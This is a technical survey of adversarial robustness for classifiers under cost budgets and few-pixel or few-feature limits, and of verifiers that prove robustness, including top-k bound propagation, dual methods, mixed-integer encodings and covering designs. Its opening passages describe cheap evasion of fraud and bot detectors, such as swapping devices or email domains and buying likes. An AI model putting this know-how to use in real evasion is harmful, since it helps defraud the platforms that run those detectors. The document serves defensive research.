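Prices also change how we find the worst case. Under a limit of k changes, an attacker of a linear score makes the k changes that add the most to it. With a price on each field, the attacker has to find the combination of changes that adds the most within the budget, which is the knapsack problem from optimisation. Suppose changing the device costs $0.10 and adds 0.2 to the score, changing the email domain costs $0.20 and adds 0.3, and changing the payment card costs $20 and adds 0.9. With $10, the best attack changes the device and the email domain and gains 0.5. With $20, it changes only the card. An attacker who always bought the best value per dollar would miss this second attack, because buying the device and email domain changes first would leave them 30 cents short of the card's price.

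Kireev and colleagues use those three prices in an experiment on about 600,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. They attacked a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10 and 57% with $30. A new card costs more than $10, so most of the successful attacks needed only a different device or email domain, at a cost of 30 cents or less. Under a limit of two changed features, changing the device and email domain would count the same as changing the device and card.

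A budget alone can still exaggerate the threat, because a sensible attacker won't spend more than the attack earns. In a second experiment, on about 3,400 Twitter accounts, the attacker tried to pass off bots as people by buying likes, retweets and similar activity. With a budget of $1,000 per account, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. When the cost could not exceed the account's value, which the study based on its number of followers, the success rate fell to 22%. If the attacker needs a profit of at least τ to make the attack worthwhile, the budget for record x is B(x) = g(x) − τ, where g(x) is the gain from that record.

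The choice of budget also affected the defence. On about 300,000 loan applications, training against an attacker with the same budget for every record gave little protection against one who weighed costs against the size of the loan, and with some settings it raised that attacker's average profit. Training with a separate budget for each record helped against both attackers. A simpler defence for the Twitter accounts was to blank out every feature that the attacker could buy, which lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. On the loans, the same step lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%.

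The dollar figures are less reliable than the comparisons. Some prices come from darknet markets and others are guesses, and the study counts the whole loan as the attacker's gain. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on estimating the attacker's costs, budget and gains. Errors in the costs matter only if the estimates are too high, however, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays low prices also withstands one who pays more.

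*Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) trains decision trees against an attacker with a total budget. The attacker has a list of rules, each of which names a feature, the values at which the rule applies, the largest change it allows and how much of the budget it uses. The attacker may apply rules in any order until the budget runs out. In the paper's data on 30,000 credit-card customers, one step can shorten a late payment by a month, lower a bill by 4,000 New Taiwan dollars or raise the credit given by 20,000. Each step uses 10 units, so a budget of 60 allows six steps, which the attacker can spread over several fields or concentrate on one. The budget therefore limits both the number of fields changed and the total change to any one field.

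Because a decision tree only compares features with thresholds, Calzavara and colleagues could search exhaustively for the most damaging attack on each test record. Their results are true worst cases under the rules, which is rare in this field. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Against an attacker with a budget of 10, their forest scored 0.765 and the better of two earlier defences scored 0.749. With a budget of 60, the scores were 0.744 and 0.622. Each model had trained against the budget it faced in the test.

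Prices take work to collect, and some research looks for substitutes. *LowProFool*, one of the attacks that *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reviews, penalizes changes to the fields that experts consider important, so the penalty represents the risk of being noticed. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) use neither prices nor expert advice in their attack, *CaFA*, so it works on any table. It lets each ordered field move by at most a fixed fraction of its range, 1/30 in the main setting, and then tries to reduce the number of changed fields. They interpret the cap as limiting the effort within each field and the count as limiting the variety of efforts. However, the count still treats a new email address and a forged diploma as equal.

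No budget ensures that the altered record could exist. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) says that an attack on tables has to respect fields that cannot change and relations among fields, as well as cost. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of an impossible web page on which all links are empty and yet 20% of them lead to other sites. They mine relations among fields from the training data and adjust each attack to satisfy them. An earlier study had found that relations of this kind made models much harder to attack, with success rates of at most 60%. Under the same type of constraint, the attack in *CaFA* reached 87.6%, so much of the apparent protection came from the weakness of the earlier attack.

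### Does it matter that people can see the changed pixels?

For images, the main complaint about count limits is that they permit conspicuous changes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, object that minimising only the number of changed pixels leaves those pixels easy to see. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, make the same observation and note that later attacks also began to control the size of the changes. If an adversarial example has to escape human notice, the complaint is right, and a limit that lets 20 pixels change by any amount is a poor model of the attacker.

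But many attackers don't need to escape notice, because often nobody looks at the picture before the classifier acts on it. Accidental damage, such as a dead pixel or a speck of dirt on a lens, involves no attempt to hide either. A count limit describes damage or tampering that is confined to a small part of the input and may be severe there. Kireev and colleagues' thief with the $2,000 payment is the same case in tabular data. I would therefore judge a count limit by whether something really confines the attacker to a few pixels, not by whether the change is visible.

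By that standard, a count limit often allows too many kinds of change. Dirt and stickers cover adjacent pixels, but a count limit lets the attacker change pixels anywhere. A patch 4 pixels high and 5 wide fits into a CIFAR-10 picture in 812 positions, while there are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from the picture. A classifier may be safe against every such patch and still fail when 20 scattered pixels are changed. Heshmati and colleagues address this by counting overlapping groups of neighbouring pixels, which steers their attack towards connected regions.

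Limiting both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change is a compromise between the two positions. Dvijotham and colleagues set a fixed limit on each, k for the number of pixels and ε for the size of the change. Heshmati and colleagues instead penalize both the number of changed pixels or groups and the largest change in the attack's objective, so the attack can trade one against the other on each picture. Zhou and colleagues first look for a change with a small L2 norm and then undo the parts that the attack doesn't need. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, they report an L2 norm 8.1% lower than that of competing attacks, with 47% of the pixels left untouched. The attack still changes about half the picture, far more than a limit of 20 pixels would allow.

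On a linear score, halving the cap on the change to each feature forces the attacker to change at least twice as many features for the same gain. A very tight cap, such as 8/255 per colour value, makes a limit on the count almost redundant, because a proof for the common L2 ball already covers changes of that size to up to 254 values. Limiting both the count and the size of each change is most useful when the cap is too loose for such a proof to help but still reflects a real constraint on the attacker, such as the alarm threshold on a hijacked sensor.

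### Where norm balls fit better, and where neither family fits

Some disturbances affect every feature. Rounding a picture to the 256 steps of an ordinary image file moves each value by at most 1/510, which is exactly an L∞ limit. Random noise in a camera sensor is closer to an L2 limit. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.009, a little over two steps on that scale, the typical L2 length of the whole change is 0.009 × √3,072, or about 0.5. A limit of 20 changed pixels would exclude practically all such noise. An L∞ limit allows every pixel to change but doesn't require it, so an attacker who changes three pixels slightly is also inside the ball. This contradicts the reason Zhou and colleagues give for calling L∞ attacks unrealistic, which is that they have to change every pixel.

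Norm balls are also easier to work with. An L∞ limit treats each feature separately, and Kireev and colleagues note that this lets researchers break a high-dimensional problem into simple one-dimensional ones. All the usual balls are convex, so a verifier that works with convex sets can use them directly, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen list established verifiers for L∞, L2 and L1. These are good reasons to start with a norm ball when nothing is known about the attacker, but they don't justify modeling a hijacked sensor as dense noise.

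Other changes suit neither family of limits. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture by ten degrees shifts its corners by almost four pixels. If the picture shows a white ship on dark water, pixel values along the edge of the hull change by most of their range, so the rotated picture is far from the original by every measure in this report, although a person sees the same ship. A limit on the angle works better, since that one number describes the whole change. Inserting words into a text causes a similar problem. One word added at the start of a sentence pushes every later word along by one place, so a count that compares the two versions position by position may include all of them.

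## How is a verifier built for norm balls extended to counts and totals?

Most of a verifier written for L∞ balls can be reused when the attacker can instead change up to k features or perturb them by a total of up to B. Many verifiers bound a network's output with functions that are linear in the input, and use the set of permitted inputs mainly to find the maximum or minimum of those functions. The maximum comes from the dual norm for an L∞ ball and from the k largest contributions for a count limit. Replacing the first formula with the second gives a verifier that is sound but often weak, because the rest of the calculation still treats each neuron as if it could reach its worst value independently of the others.

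### Where the input set enters the dual method

A network computes in stages. If x₀ is the input, stage l forms weighted sums and then applies a nonlinear function h, such as ReLU, to each of them:

z_l = W_l x_l + b_l, then x_{l+1} = h(z_l).

The verifier has to find the largest lead that a wrong class can gain over the correct one while every stage obeys these equations. The dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues stops requiring the equations to hold. Instead, it multiplies the difference between the two sides of each equation by a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds the result to the lead. A genuine run of the network obeys every equation, so the added terms are all zero and its lead stays the same. The maximum now also covers impossible runs, in which the stages disagree, so it is at least as large as the true maximum whatever the multipliers are.

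Without the equations, nothing connects one stage to the next, and the problem splits into small independent ones. Each hidden activation goes to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Each weighted sum becomes a problem in one variable. For ReLU this means comparing at most three values, at the two ends of the range and at zero. The input appears in one term only:

max_{x ∈ S_in} v·x − b₀·μ₀, with v = −W₀ᵀμ₀,

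where μ₀ holds the prices on the weighted sums of the first layer. The verifier then adjusts all the prices to make the total as low as possible. The total is a convex function of the prices, so a simple descent method can approach its minimum. Every choice of prices gives a valid bound, which means that the user can stop the search at any time and keep the result.

To change the attacker, we change how we solve that one term. Every solution is v·x̂, where x̂ is the original input, plus the most that the attacker can gain.

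| Limit on the attacker | Largest value of v·x |
|---|---|
| Norm ball of radius ε | v·x̂ + ε times the dual norm of v |
| At most k features, inside a box | v·x̂ + the k largest contributions |
| Total of B, no box | v·x̂ + B maxᵢ\|vᵢ\| |
| Total of B, inside a box | v·x̂ + the gain from spending B greedily, largest \|vᵢ\| first |

Dvijotham and colleagues derive the formulas for the norm ball and the count in their paper's appendix. A limit on the total without a box needs no separate derivation, because it is the L1 norm ball. The norm formula in the table is the one to implement, since the one printed in the paper omits the radius and v·x̂ and has the sign for a minimum instead of a maximum.

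The permitted set need not resemble a ball. Dvijotham and colleagues give the example of an input that records which edges of a graph are present, where those edges must form a spanning tree, meaning that they connect all the nodes without a loop. A standard algorithm finds the best spanning tree for any edge weights, which solves the input term. However, none of the paper's experiments uses a count limit. Its image experiments use only L∞ limits, and on networks with smooth nonlinear functions the bounds were nearly tight for changes of up to about 2/255. An attacker with a count limit can move a feature through its whole range, so we can infer little from those results about how tight the bounds would be under such a limit.

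### The ranges inside the network

The input set also affects the ranges that the dual method needs for every weighted sum and activation before it starts. Dvijotham and colleagues stress that the quality of the bound depends on these ranges. The simplest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which starts from the lowest and highest value of each feature and works forward through the layers. Under a count limit without a cap, those values describe the whole box, so the count limit has no effect on the ranges.

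A network with a single hidden neuron shows what this costs. Take two black pixels with values between 0 and 1, and an attacker who may change one of them. The neuron computes z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the output is ReLU(z). Turning one pixel white gives z = 0.5, so the true maximum of the output is 0.5. With a price of m on the equation for z, the dual bound is

max_z [ReLU(z) − mz] + max_x m(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5m.

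The first maximum uses the range of z and the second uses the input set.

| Range of z | Input term | Lowest bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| From the box, −0.5 to 1.5 | Over the box | 1.5 |
| From the box, −0.5 to 1.5 | Over the count set | 0.75 |
| From the count set, −0.5 to 0.5 | Over the count set | 0.5 |

If the attacker needs an output of 0.6 to change the label, only the last version proves that the picture is safe. Correcting the input term halves the bound, but the range of z must also be computed under the limit on the number of changed features. Dvijotham and colleagues do this by treating each neuron in turn as the output and bounding it with the same dual method. Every range is then based on the correct input set, but each neuron requires one more optimisation.

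### Bound propagation with the k largest contributions

Bound propagation finds the ranges layer by layer, with less computation. For each neuron, the verifier constructs two linear functions of the input, one that never exceeds the neuron's value on the permitted set and one that never falls below it. The minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper function over that set give the neuron's range.

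In the first layer the weighted sums are already linear. Later layers need linear limits on ReLU. If z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper limit is the straight line that joins the ends of the ReLU curve. Together with the curve's own two arms, it encloses a triangle. If the range of z doesn't cross zero, ReLU is linear there and the limits are exact.

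Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, apply the count limit k in the first layer. They bound each first-layer neuron by its value on the original picture, plus or minus the sum of its k largest absolute weights. From the second layer on, they use ordinary interval arithmetic. The first-layer formula treats every pixel as able to rise or fall by 1, whatever its original value. A pixel at 0.2 with a weight of 0.5 can change the neuron by between −0.1 and 0.4, but the formula allows −0.5 to 0.5. Xu and colleagues (2020), whose work underlies the library auto_LiRPA, proposed a similar bound.

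Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use the actual contributions instead. They also keep the linear functions in terms of the input throughout the network, so they can apply the top-k bound to every neuron, not only those in the first layer. Like bound propagation over a box, the method takes time proportional to the number of features, and it works with whatever linear bounds on ReLU the verifier already uses.

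Their worked example has three features between −1 and 1, with original values −0.3, 0 and 0.65, and the attacker may change two. One first-layer neuron computes

2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃,

which is 3.95 at the original input. To make it as small as possible, the attacker can move the first feature down to −1, which lowers the sum by 1.4. Moving the second up to 1 lowers it by 3, and moving the third down to −1 lowers it by 11.55. Bound propagation over the box subtracts all three and gets −12. The top-k bound subtracts the two largest and gets −10.6, which is the exact minimum.

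The L1-like set is the convex hull of the count set without the restriction to the box, so the worst case is 3.95 − 23.1 = −19.15, where 23.1 is twice the largest contribution. The third feature would have to fall to −2.65 to reach this value, but its lower limit is −1.

The same contributions in the other direction give the upper ends. The lower and upper ends together determine how far the upper line lies above ReLU at z = 0.

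| Set | Range of the neuron | Gap between the upper line and ReLU at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −12 to 12 | 6.00 |
| Count limit of 2 | −10.6 to 9.55 | 5.02 |
| L1-like set | −19.15 to 9.95 | 6.55 |

The network in the example feeds two such neurons into an output, and the verifier must prove that the output never falls below zero. It can only show that the output lies between −1 and 32 over the box. The top-k bound gives an interval of 0.05 to 31.15, which proves the property. Bound propagation over the L1-like set fails to prove it. The top-k bound succeeds through small improvements at every neuron, since each narrower range also brings the linear limits closer to the ReLU curve.

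### Nearly the same volume, but much looser bounds

The L1-like set does worse than the box here, even though with many features it has almost the same volume as the convex hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derive exact volumes for both. For k = 2 and d features, the share of the L1-like set that lies outside the box is d/2^d, which is 37.5% with three features but only 0.002% with twenty. The box approximates the hull's volume very poorly. With twenty features, its volume is about 2.3 trillion times that of the L1-like set.

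They compared the three bounds on three networks, using one image per network. They drew random groups of up to 200 pixels, 500 groups of each size, and tested whether each bound could prove that changing at most k pixels within the group could not alter the label, for k from 1 to 6. The top-k bound never proved fewer cases than the box and often proved more, especially when k was small or the group was large. The L1-like set did much worse than the top-k bound for every k above 1, and worse than the box for k above 4.

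This happens because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, and corners take up almost no volume in high dimensions. The tiny part of the L1-like set outside the box consists of spikes along which a single pixel moves up to k times its allowed distance. The box therefore gives the tighter bound whenever k times the largest contribution exceeds the sum of all contributions. For the lower end in the example, these values are 23.1 and 15.95 at k = 2, so the box is already tighter there. At k = 1, the L1-like set and the top-k bound give identical results, because a single feature cannot use more than its full range.

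### Why an exact input step isn't enough

The top-k bound finds the exact extremes of any linear function under a count limit, so that step cannot be improved. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bound against an attacker who may change any one pixel. For each of eight networks, they took the first 100 test pictures and compared the number it proved robust with the true number of robust pictures, obtained from a complete verifier.

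| Data | Network | Correctly classified | Robust to any one-pixel change | Proved by the top-k bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×200, PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall, PGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | ConvMed, PGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmall, PGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMed, PGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
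| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall, PGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

Networks labelled PGD were trained with attacked pictures, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing. The first network is fully connected, so each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. The others are convolutional, so each neuron in their first layers receives input only from a small window of the layer before. The bound works well on the fully connected network. On the largest MNIST network and on every network for the other two datasets, it proves no picture robust, although most of them are.

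The loss comes from the linear limits on ReLU. Each neuron whose range crosses zero adds an error to the final bound, and these errors add up even if no single attack could disturb all of the neurons. For example, when a convolutional layer moves a 4-by-4 window over a 32-by-32 picture in steps of two, there are 225 window positions, and any one pixel lies in at most four of them. An attacker who changes one pixel can affect only the neurons at those positions, but the attacker may choose any pixel, so the verifier has to widen the ranges at all 225. In a fully connected layer, a single pixel can affect every neuron, which may partly explain why the bound works better there.

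The dual method has the same weakness. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the best possible dual variables give the same bound as the linear program that replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. Optimising the dual variables further therefore can't reduce the error from the triangles. A verifier needs narrower ranges, for instance by considering fewer pixels at a time, or a relaxation that treats several neurons together.

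### Training the network to suit the bound

Another way to get more proofs is to train the network differently. For each training picture, Chiang and colleagues compute a lower bound on every margin and use these bounds in place of the scores in the usual training loss. The network then learns weights that make the bounds tight as well as favourable. Training on wide ranges from the beginning is unstable, so they start with ranges of zero width and widen them gradually.

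| Data | k | Correctly classified | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | 4 | 97.8% | 90.8% |
| MNIST | 10 | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37.0% | 25.6% |

These networks are small and fully connected. On CIFAR-10 at k = 1, the trained network is proved robust on 40% of the test pictures, whereas the top-k bound proved none on the CIFAR-10 network that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested. That network did better in practice, though, with 70 of 100 pictures classified correctly and 61 truly robust to one changed pixel. Training for the bound allows more pictures to be proved robust but lowers accuracy. The comparison is slightly uneven because Chiang and colleagues' formula adds up the k largest single weights. Applied as printed to a colour picture, it counts colour values instead of pixels,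 so the attacker is weaker.

On MNIST, certified accuracy against an attacker who can change any four pixels was 90.8%, surprisingly close to the 91.5% of a comparable defence against an attacker who can repaint a 2-by-2 patch anywhere in the picture. The first attacker is stronger, since every such patch is also a set of four pixels. The count limit also takes less computation to check, because the top-k bound covers all 15.6 billion choices of four pixels in one pass, while the verifier for patches has to test each of the 729 positions separately.

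Convolutional networks also did worse than fully connected ones here. With k = 10, an attacker could change all nine pixels in any 3 by 3 first-layer window of a greyscale image, so the limit on changed pixels would not restrict any first-layer neuron. Chiang and colleagues therefore enlarged the windows to 11 by 11. Even with the larger windows, certified accuracy fell from 90.8% for a fully connected network to 75.9% for a convolutional one on MNIST with k = 4, and from 25.6% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 with k = 10.

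### The same problem with L2 limits, and what carries over to L1

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that bound propagation can also be extremely loose for an L2 ball, even though the ball is convex and has a simple formula for the input step. The verifier applies the exact L2 formula at the end, but it constructs the linear limits for the smallest box around the ball. The box's corners are √d times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where d is the number of features, and the bounds can be looser by the same factor.

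An example is the sum ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀), where every input starts at zero and can range from −1 to 1. The upper line for each ReLU is x/2 + 1/2, so the sum is at most half the sum of the inputs plus 50. The constant 50 is needed if all inputs can move by 1 at once. If a stricter limit on the attacker prevents this, a smaller constant is enough. ReLU(x) exceeds x/2 by |x|/2, so the constant only has to cover half of the inputs' largest possible L1 norm.

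| Limit on the attacker | Constant from the box | Smallest valid constant | Bound with the box constant | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ radius 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| L2 radius 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 10 |
| Total of 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1 |
| One input, movable by 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1 |

The input step is exact in every row, but the constant is ten times too large under the L2 limit and a hundred times too large under the total and count limits. In this calculation, the factor is √d for an L2 ball, d for an L1 ball that just reaches the sides of the box, and d/k for a count limit. The problem that Chiu and colleagues describe for L2 is therefore more severe for counts and totals.

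Chiu and colleagues address this by keeping the slopes that bound propagation has found and recomputing the constant for the L2 ball. They derive the new constant from semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that can represent links between neurons but becomes very slow on large networks. They then reduce the optimisation problem to a formula with one extra adjustable number per layer. For a single layer of ReLUs with the original input at zero, the formula gives the smallest valid constant, which is 5 in the example. In other cases, the constant it gives is valid but may not be the smallest.

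On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and an L2 radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of 200 images robust, while the established verifier α-CROWN proved 2.5%. Attacks showed that at most 72.5% were robust. On a small MNIST network with a radius of 1, however, SDP-CROWN proved 32.5%, while three verifiers that split the problem into cases or add further constraints proved between 36% and 41%.

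All the networks in these tests were trained to keep any layer from stretching changes much. This training favours any method that relies on the layers' largest stretching factors, including the new method, which has to bound the L2 size of the change at every layer and does so by multiplying those factors. Multiplying the factors without any bound propagation already proved 47.5% on the large network.

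We can also recompute the constant for L1, which is easy for a single layer at zero. In the example, the smallest constant is half the total budget, or k/2 if each input can move by 1. The published formula doesn't apply directly because its derivation starts from a limit on the sum of squares. We could still use it for a total of B by enclosing the L1 ball in an L2 ball of the same radius. This would lower the constant in the example from 50 to 5, though 0.5 would be enough.

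Limits on counts and totals are harder to use in deeper layers. If one pixel reaches each of a layer's 200 neurons with a weight of 0.1, changing that pixel by 1 changes the layer by a total of 20. All 200 neurons change, so the limit of one changed feature no longer restricts anything. The L2 size of the change grows only from 1 to 1.4. A verifier that recomputes its constants at every layer may therefore do better to switch to L2 after the first layer, even if the original limit was a count or a total.

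That wouldn't help much against an attacker who can set pixels to any value. Allowing 20 free pixels needs an L2 radius of 7.75, far beyond the largest radius in Chiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 24/255 (about 0.09). The idea looks more promising for small totals and for counts with a tight cap. A bound propagation method by Behl and colleagues (2021) handles one related set exactly. It works on a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that it can represent their L1-like set. The method cannot yet add the box, and without the box that set gave very loose bounds for every k above 1.

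### Proofs for word replacement

Researchers faced the count limit in text before most of this work on images. Jia and colleagues (2019) used interval arithmetic to verify classifiers against an attacker who may replace every word in a sentence with a permitted substitute. With no limit on the number of replacements, each word can have its own independent range. Huang and colleagues (2019) allowed only some of the words to change. According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, Huang's group considered the convex hull of the permitted sentences infeasible to work with and enclosed it in a simplex. For a similar task, Xu and colleagues (2020) used dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a problem from the solutions to smaller ones.

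The two approaches can differ on a linear score. Suppose an attacker may replace two words of a four-word sentence, and the best substitutes for the four words would raise the score by 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. One simplex that contains all permitted sentences has the original sentence as one corner, and its other corners lie twice as far from the original as each single replacement. The largest gain over this simplex is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which comes from the second word alone. No permitted sentence achieves this gain, for the same reason that the bound of −19.15 was unattainable in the three-feature example.

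A dynamic program can go through the sentence one word at a time. Let G(i, j) be the largest gain from the first i words with at most j replacements, and gᵢ the gain from the best substitute for word i. The attacker either leaves word i alone or replaces it, so

G(i, j) = max( G(i − 1, j), G(i − 1, j − 1) + gᵢ ).

After two words, the best gain with two replacements is 1.2. The third word doesn't improve it, and the fourth raises it to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is the true maximum. When the gains add up, as they do here, picking the two largest gives the same answer with less work.

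For a linear score, the verifier can also find each gᵢ by trying each substitute, which avoids the loose box around them. If the original word is (0, 0), the substitutes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both weights are 1, the true gain is 1, but the box also contains (1, 1), which gives a gain of 2.

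## How can robustness to every choice of k pixels be proved exactly?

The top-k bound covers all the attacker's choices of pixels at once, but on convolutional networks it is often too loose to prove robustness. A verifier can tighten it by dividing the choices into groups and proving robustness for each group separately. The verifier is complete if an exact solver then settles the groups on which the bounds fail, but the number of choices makes this difficult.

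An MNIST picture has 784 pixels. An attacker can choose four of them in 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ways, five in 2.4 × 10¹² ways and six in 3.2 × 10¹⁴ ways, so each extra pixel multiplies the number of choices by more than a hundred. For any one choice, the permitted pictures form a box, which any verifier for L∞ limits can check. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such check on a small network took about 16 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, checking every set of five pixels would take one GPU more than 1,200 years.

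### Searching through the sets

An earlier method searches through the sets of pixels directly. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, look for the largest number of pixels that can be changed without changing the label, whichever pixels an attacker picks and whatever values they are given, rather than fixing k in advance. They average this number over a test set and prove that the problem is NP-hard.

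For every set of t pixels, the method lets those pixels vary and records the largest drop in the score of the correct class. If no set of t pixels can change the label, a successful attack must change at least t + 1 pixels. Any adversarial example gives an upper limit on the fewest pixels an attack needs to change. The user can stop the search at any time and still have both a lower and an upper limit.

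With 20 MNIST pictures and t = 1, the search involves 15,680 optimisation problems with one variable each, which a GPU can solve together. Ruan and colleagues solve them by trying values on a grid. With ten values per pixel, a search over all sets of five pixels would run the network 2.4 × 10¹⁷ times for a single picture. A grid also leaves gaps, so it proves robustness only if we know how much the scores can change between neighbouring points. Ruan and colleagues show that their two limits meet in finite time, but concede that this may be impractical for large networks.

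### One yes-or-no variable per pixel

A mixed-integer solver can handle the choice of pixels and the network in a single problem. Each pixel gets a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker may change the pixel and 0 if not. If the pixel has original value x̂ᵢ and limits aᵢ and bᵢ, the count limit becomes

x̂ᵢ − (x̂ᵢ − aᵢ)sᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̂ᵢ + (bᵢ − x̂ᵢ)sᵢ, with Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ k.

When sᵢ = 0, both ends equal x̂ᵢ, so the pixel cannot change. When sᵢ = 1, it can take any value in its range. In a colour picture, the three values of a pixel share one sᵢ.

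The network needs yes-or-no variables too. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A variable p records whether z is positive, and the output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ up, h ≤ z − l(1 − p).

These conditions force h = z when p = 1 and h = 0 when p = 0, so they describe ReLU exactly. The solver then searches for a picture on which a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. If no such picture exists for any wrong class, the original is safe.

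Solvers usually start by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The pixel conditions then describe exactly the convex hull of the count set, and each ReLU is replaced by its triangle relaxation. The first bound therefore has the same weakness as the bounds in the previous section. To improve it, the solver fixes a variable at 0 in one copy of the problem and at 1 in another, then repeats this with other variables in each copy. The number of copies can double with each variable, and there are 784 variables for the pixels and often thousands for the ReLUs. Fixing a pixel variable at 0 does little to improve the bound, because the attacker can still choose from 783 other pixels.

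Deng and colleagues tested this encoding with k from 3 to 6. They counted a picture as a candidate if the network classified it correctly and they knew of no successful attack that changed at most k pixels. On fully connected networks with up to 1,536 neurons, the solver proved robustness in 1,245 of 1,817 candidate cases. It proved robustness in none of the cases on convolutional networks, which all had at least 3,604 neurons.

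The solver's problem is much easier once the k pixels are chosen. If only five pixels can vary, for example, far fewer neurons have ranges that cross zero, so fewer yes-or-no variables remain. The solver is therefore useful as a last resort for small sets of pixels on which quicker bounds fail.

### Seven triples in place of 21 pairs

If a network is safe when 30 particular pixels all vary freely, it is also safe when only five of those 30 do. One proof for a large set of pixels therefore covers every smaller set inside it. To use this, we need a covering design, which is a collection of large sets (called blocks) such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block.

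Take a picture with seven pixels and an attacker who may change two. There are 21 pairs, and these seven triples contain all of them:

{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 7}.

For instance, pixels 2 and 6 appear together in {2, 6, 7}. Seven box proofs can therefore replace 21. Fewer than seven triples could not cover all 21 pairs, because each triple contains only three pairs.

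The number of checks falls quickly as the blocks get larger. A block of 34 pixels contains 46,376 sets of four. If such blocks could cover every set of four pixels in an MNIST image exactly once, checking about 337,000 blocks would replace 15.6 billion separate checks.

Larger blocks reduce the number further, but robustness is harder to prove for them. The ranges inside the network widen as more pixels vary, so the bounds get looser. A block may also contain an adversarial example that changes 30 pixels. The box proof must then fail, even if no change to four pixels changes the classification.

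### Choosing and splitting blocks

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built a verifier called Calzone on this idea in 2023. As Shapira and colleagues describe it, Calzone begins by testing 400 random sets of pixels of each size up to 99. For each size m, this gives an estimate of p(m), the share of blocks that bound propagation can prove, and a(m), the average time it takes. Calzone then calculates how best to split a block that has failed. In essence, the expected time to deal with a failed block of m pixels is

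T(m) = min over m′ < m of N(m, m′) × [a(m′) + (1 − p(m′)) T(m′)],

where N(m, m′) is the number of blocks of m′ pixels that cover every set of k pixels within the failed block. The first term in the brackets is the time to check a smaller block, and the second is the expected time for splitting it again if it fails too. Working upwards from the smallest size gives the best next size for every block.

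Calzone then covers the picture with blocks of pixels, so that every set of k pixels lies in some block, and checks each block. When a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks in the same way and checks those. When a block of only k pixels fails, the mixed-integer solver either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example. The method is therefore sound and complete.

The first covering accounts for most of the computation, and Calzone's coverings had far more blocks than the Schönheim bound, a lower limit on the number of blocks needed when all have the same size. On 784 pixels, they averaged about four times this limit for k = 4 and more than eight times for k = 5. Calzone often failed to finish within five hours for k = 5.

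### Borrowing blocks from a larger geometry

The next verifier, CoVerD, takes its first covering from projective geometry. The seven triples above are a small example, the lines of a geometry with seven points in which exactly one line passes through any two points. Such coverings use very few blocks but exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them. CoVerD therefore starts from a much larger geometry, assigns each pixel to a randomly chosen point and deletes the unused points from every block.

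If the picture has only four pixels, we delete points 5, 6 and 7 from the seven triples. This leaves {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and three single-pixel blocks, which the verifier can ignore. The remaining blocks still cover all six pairs. If the full geometry has n′ points and K′ points per block, the blocks for a picture with n pixels contain nK′/n′ pixels on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average and the variance of the block sizes don't depend on which points the pixels are assigned to. The variance never exceeds the average, so very large blocks are rare.

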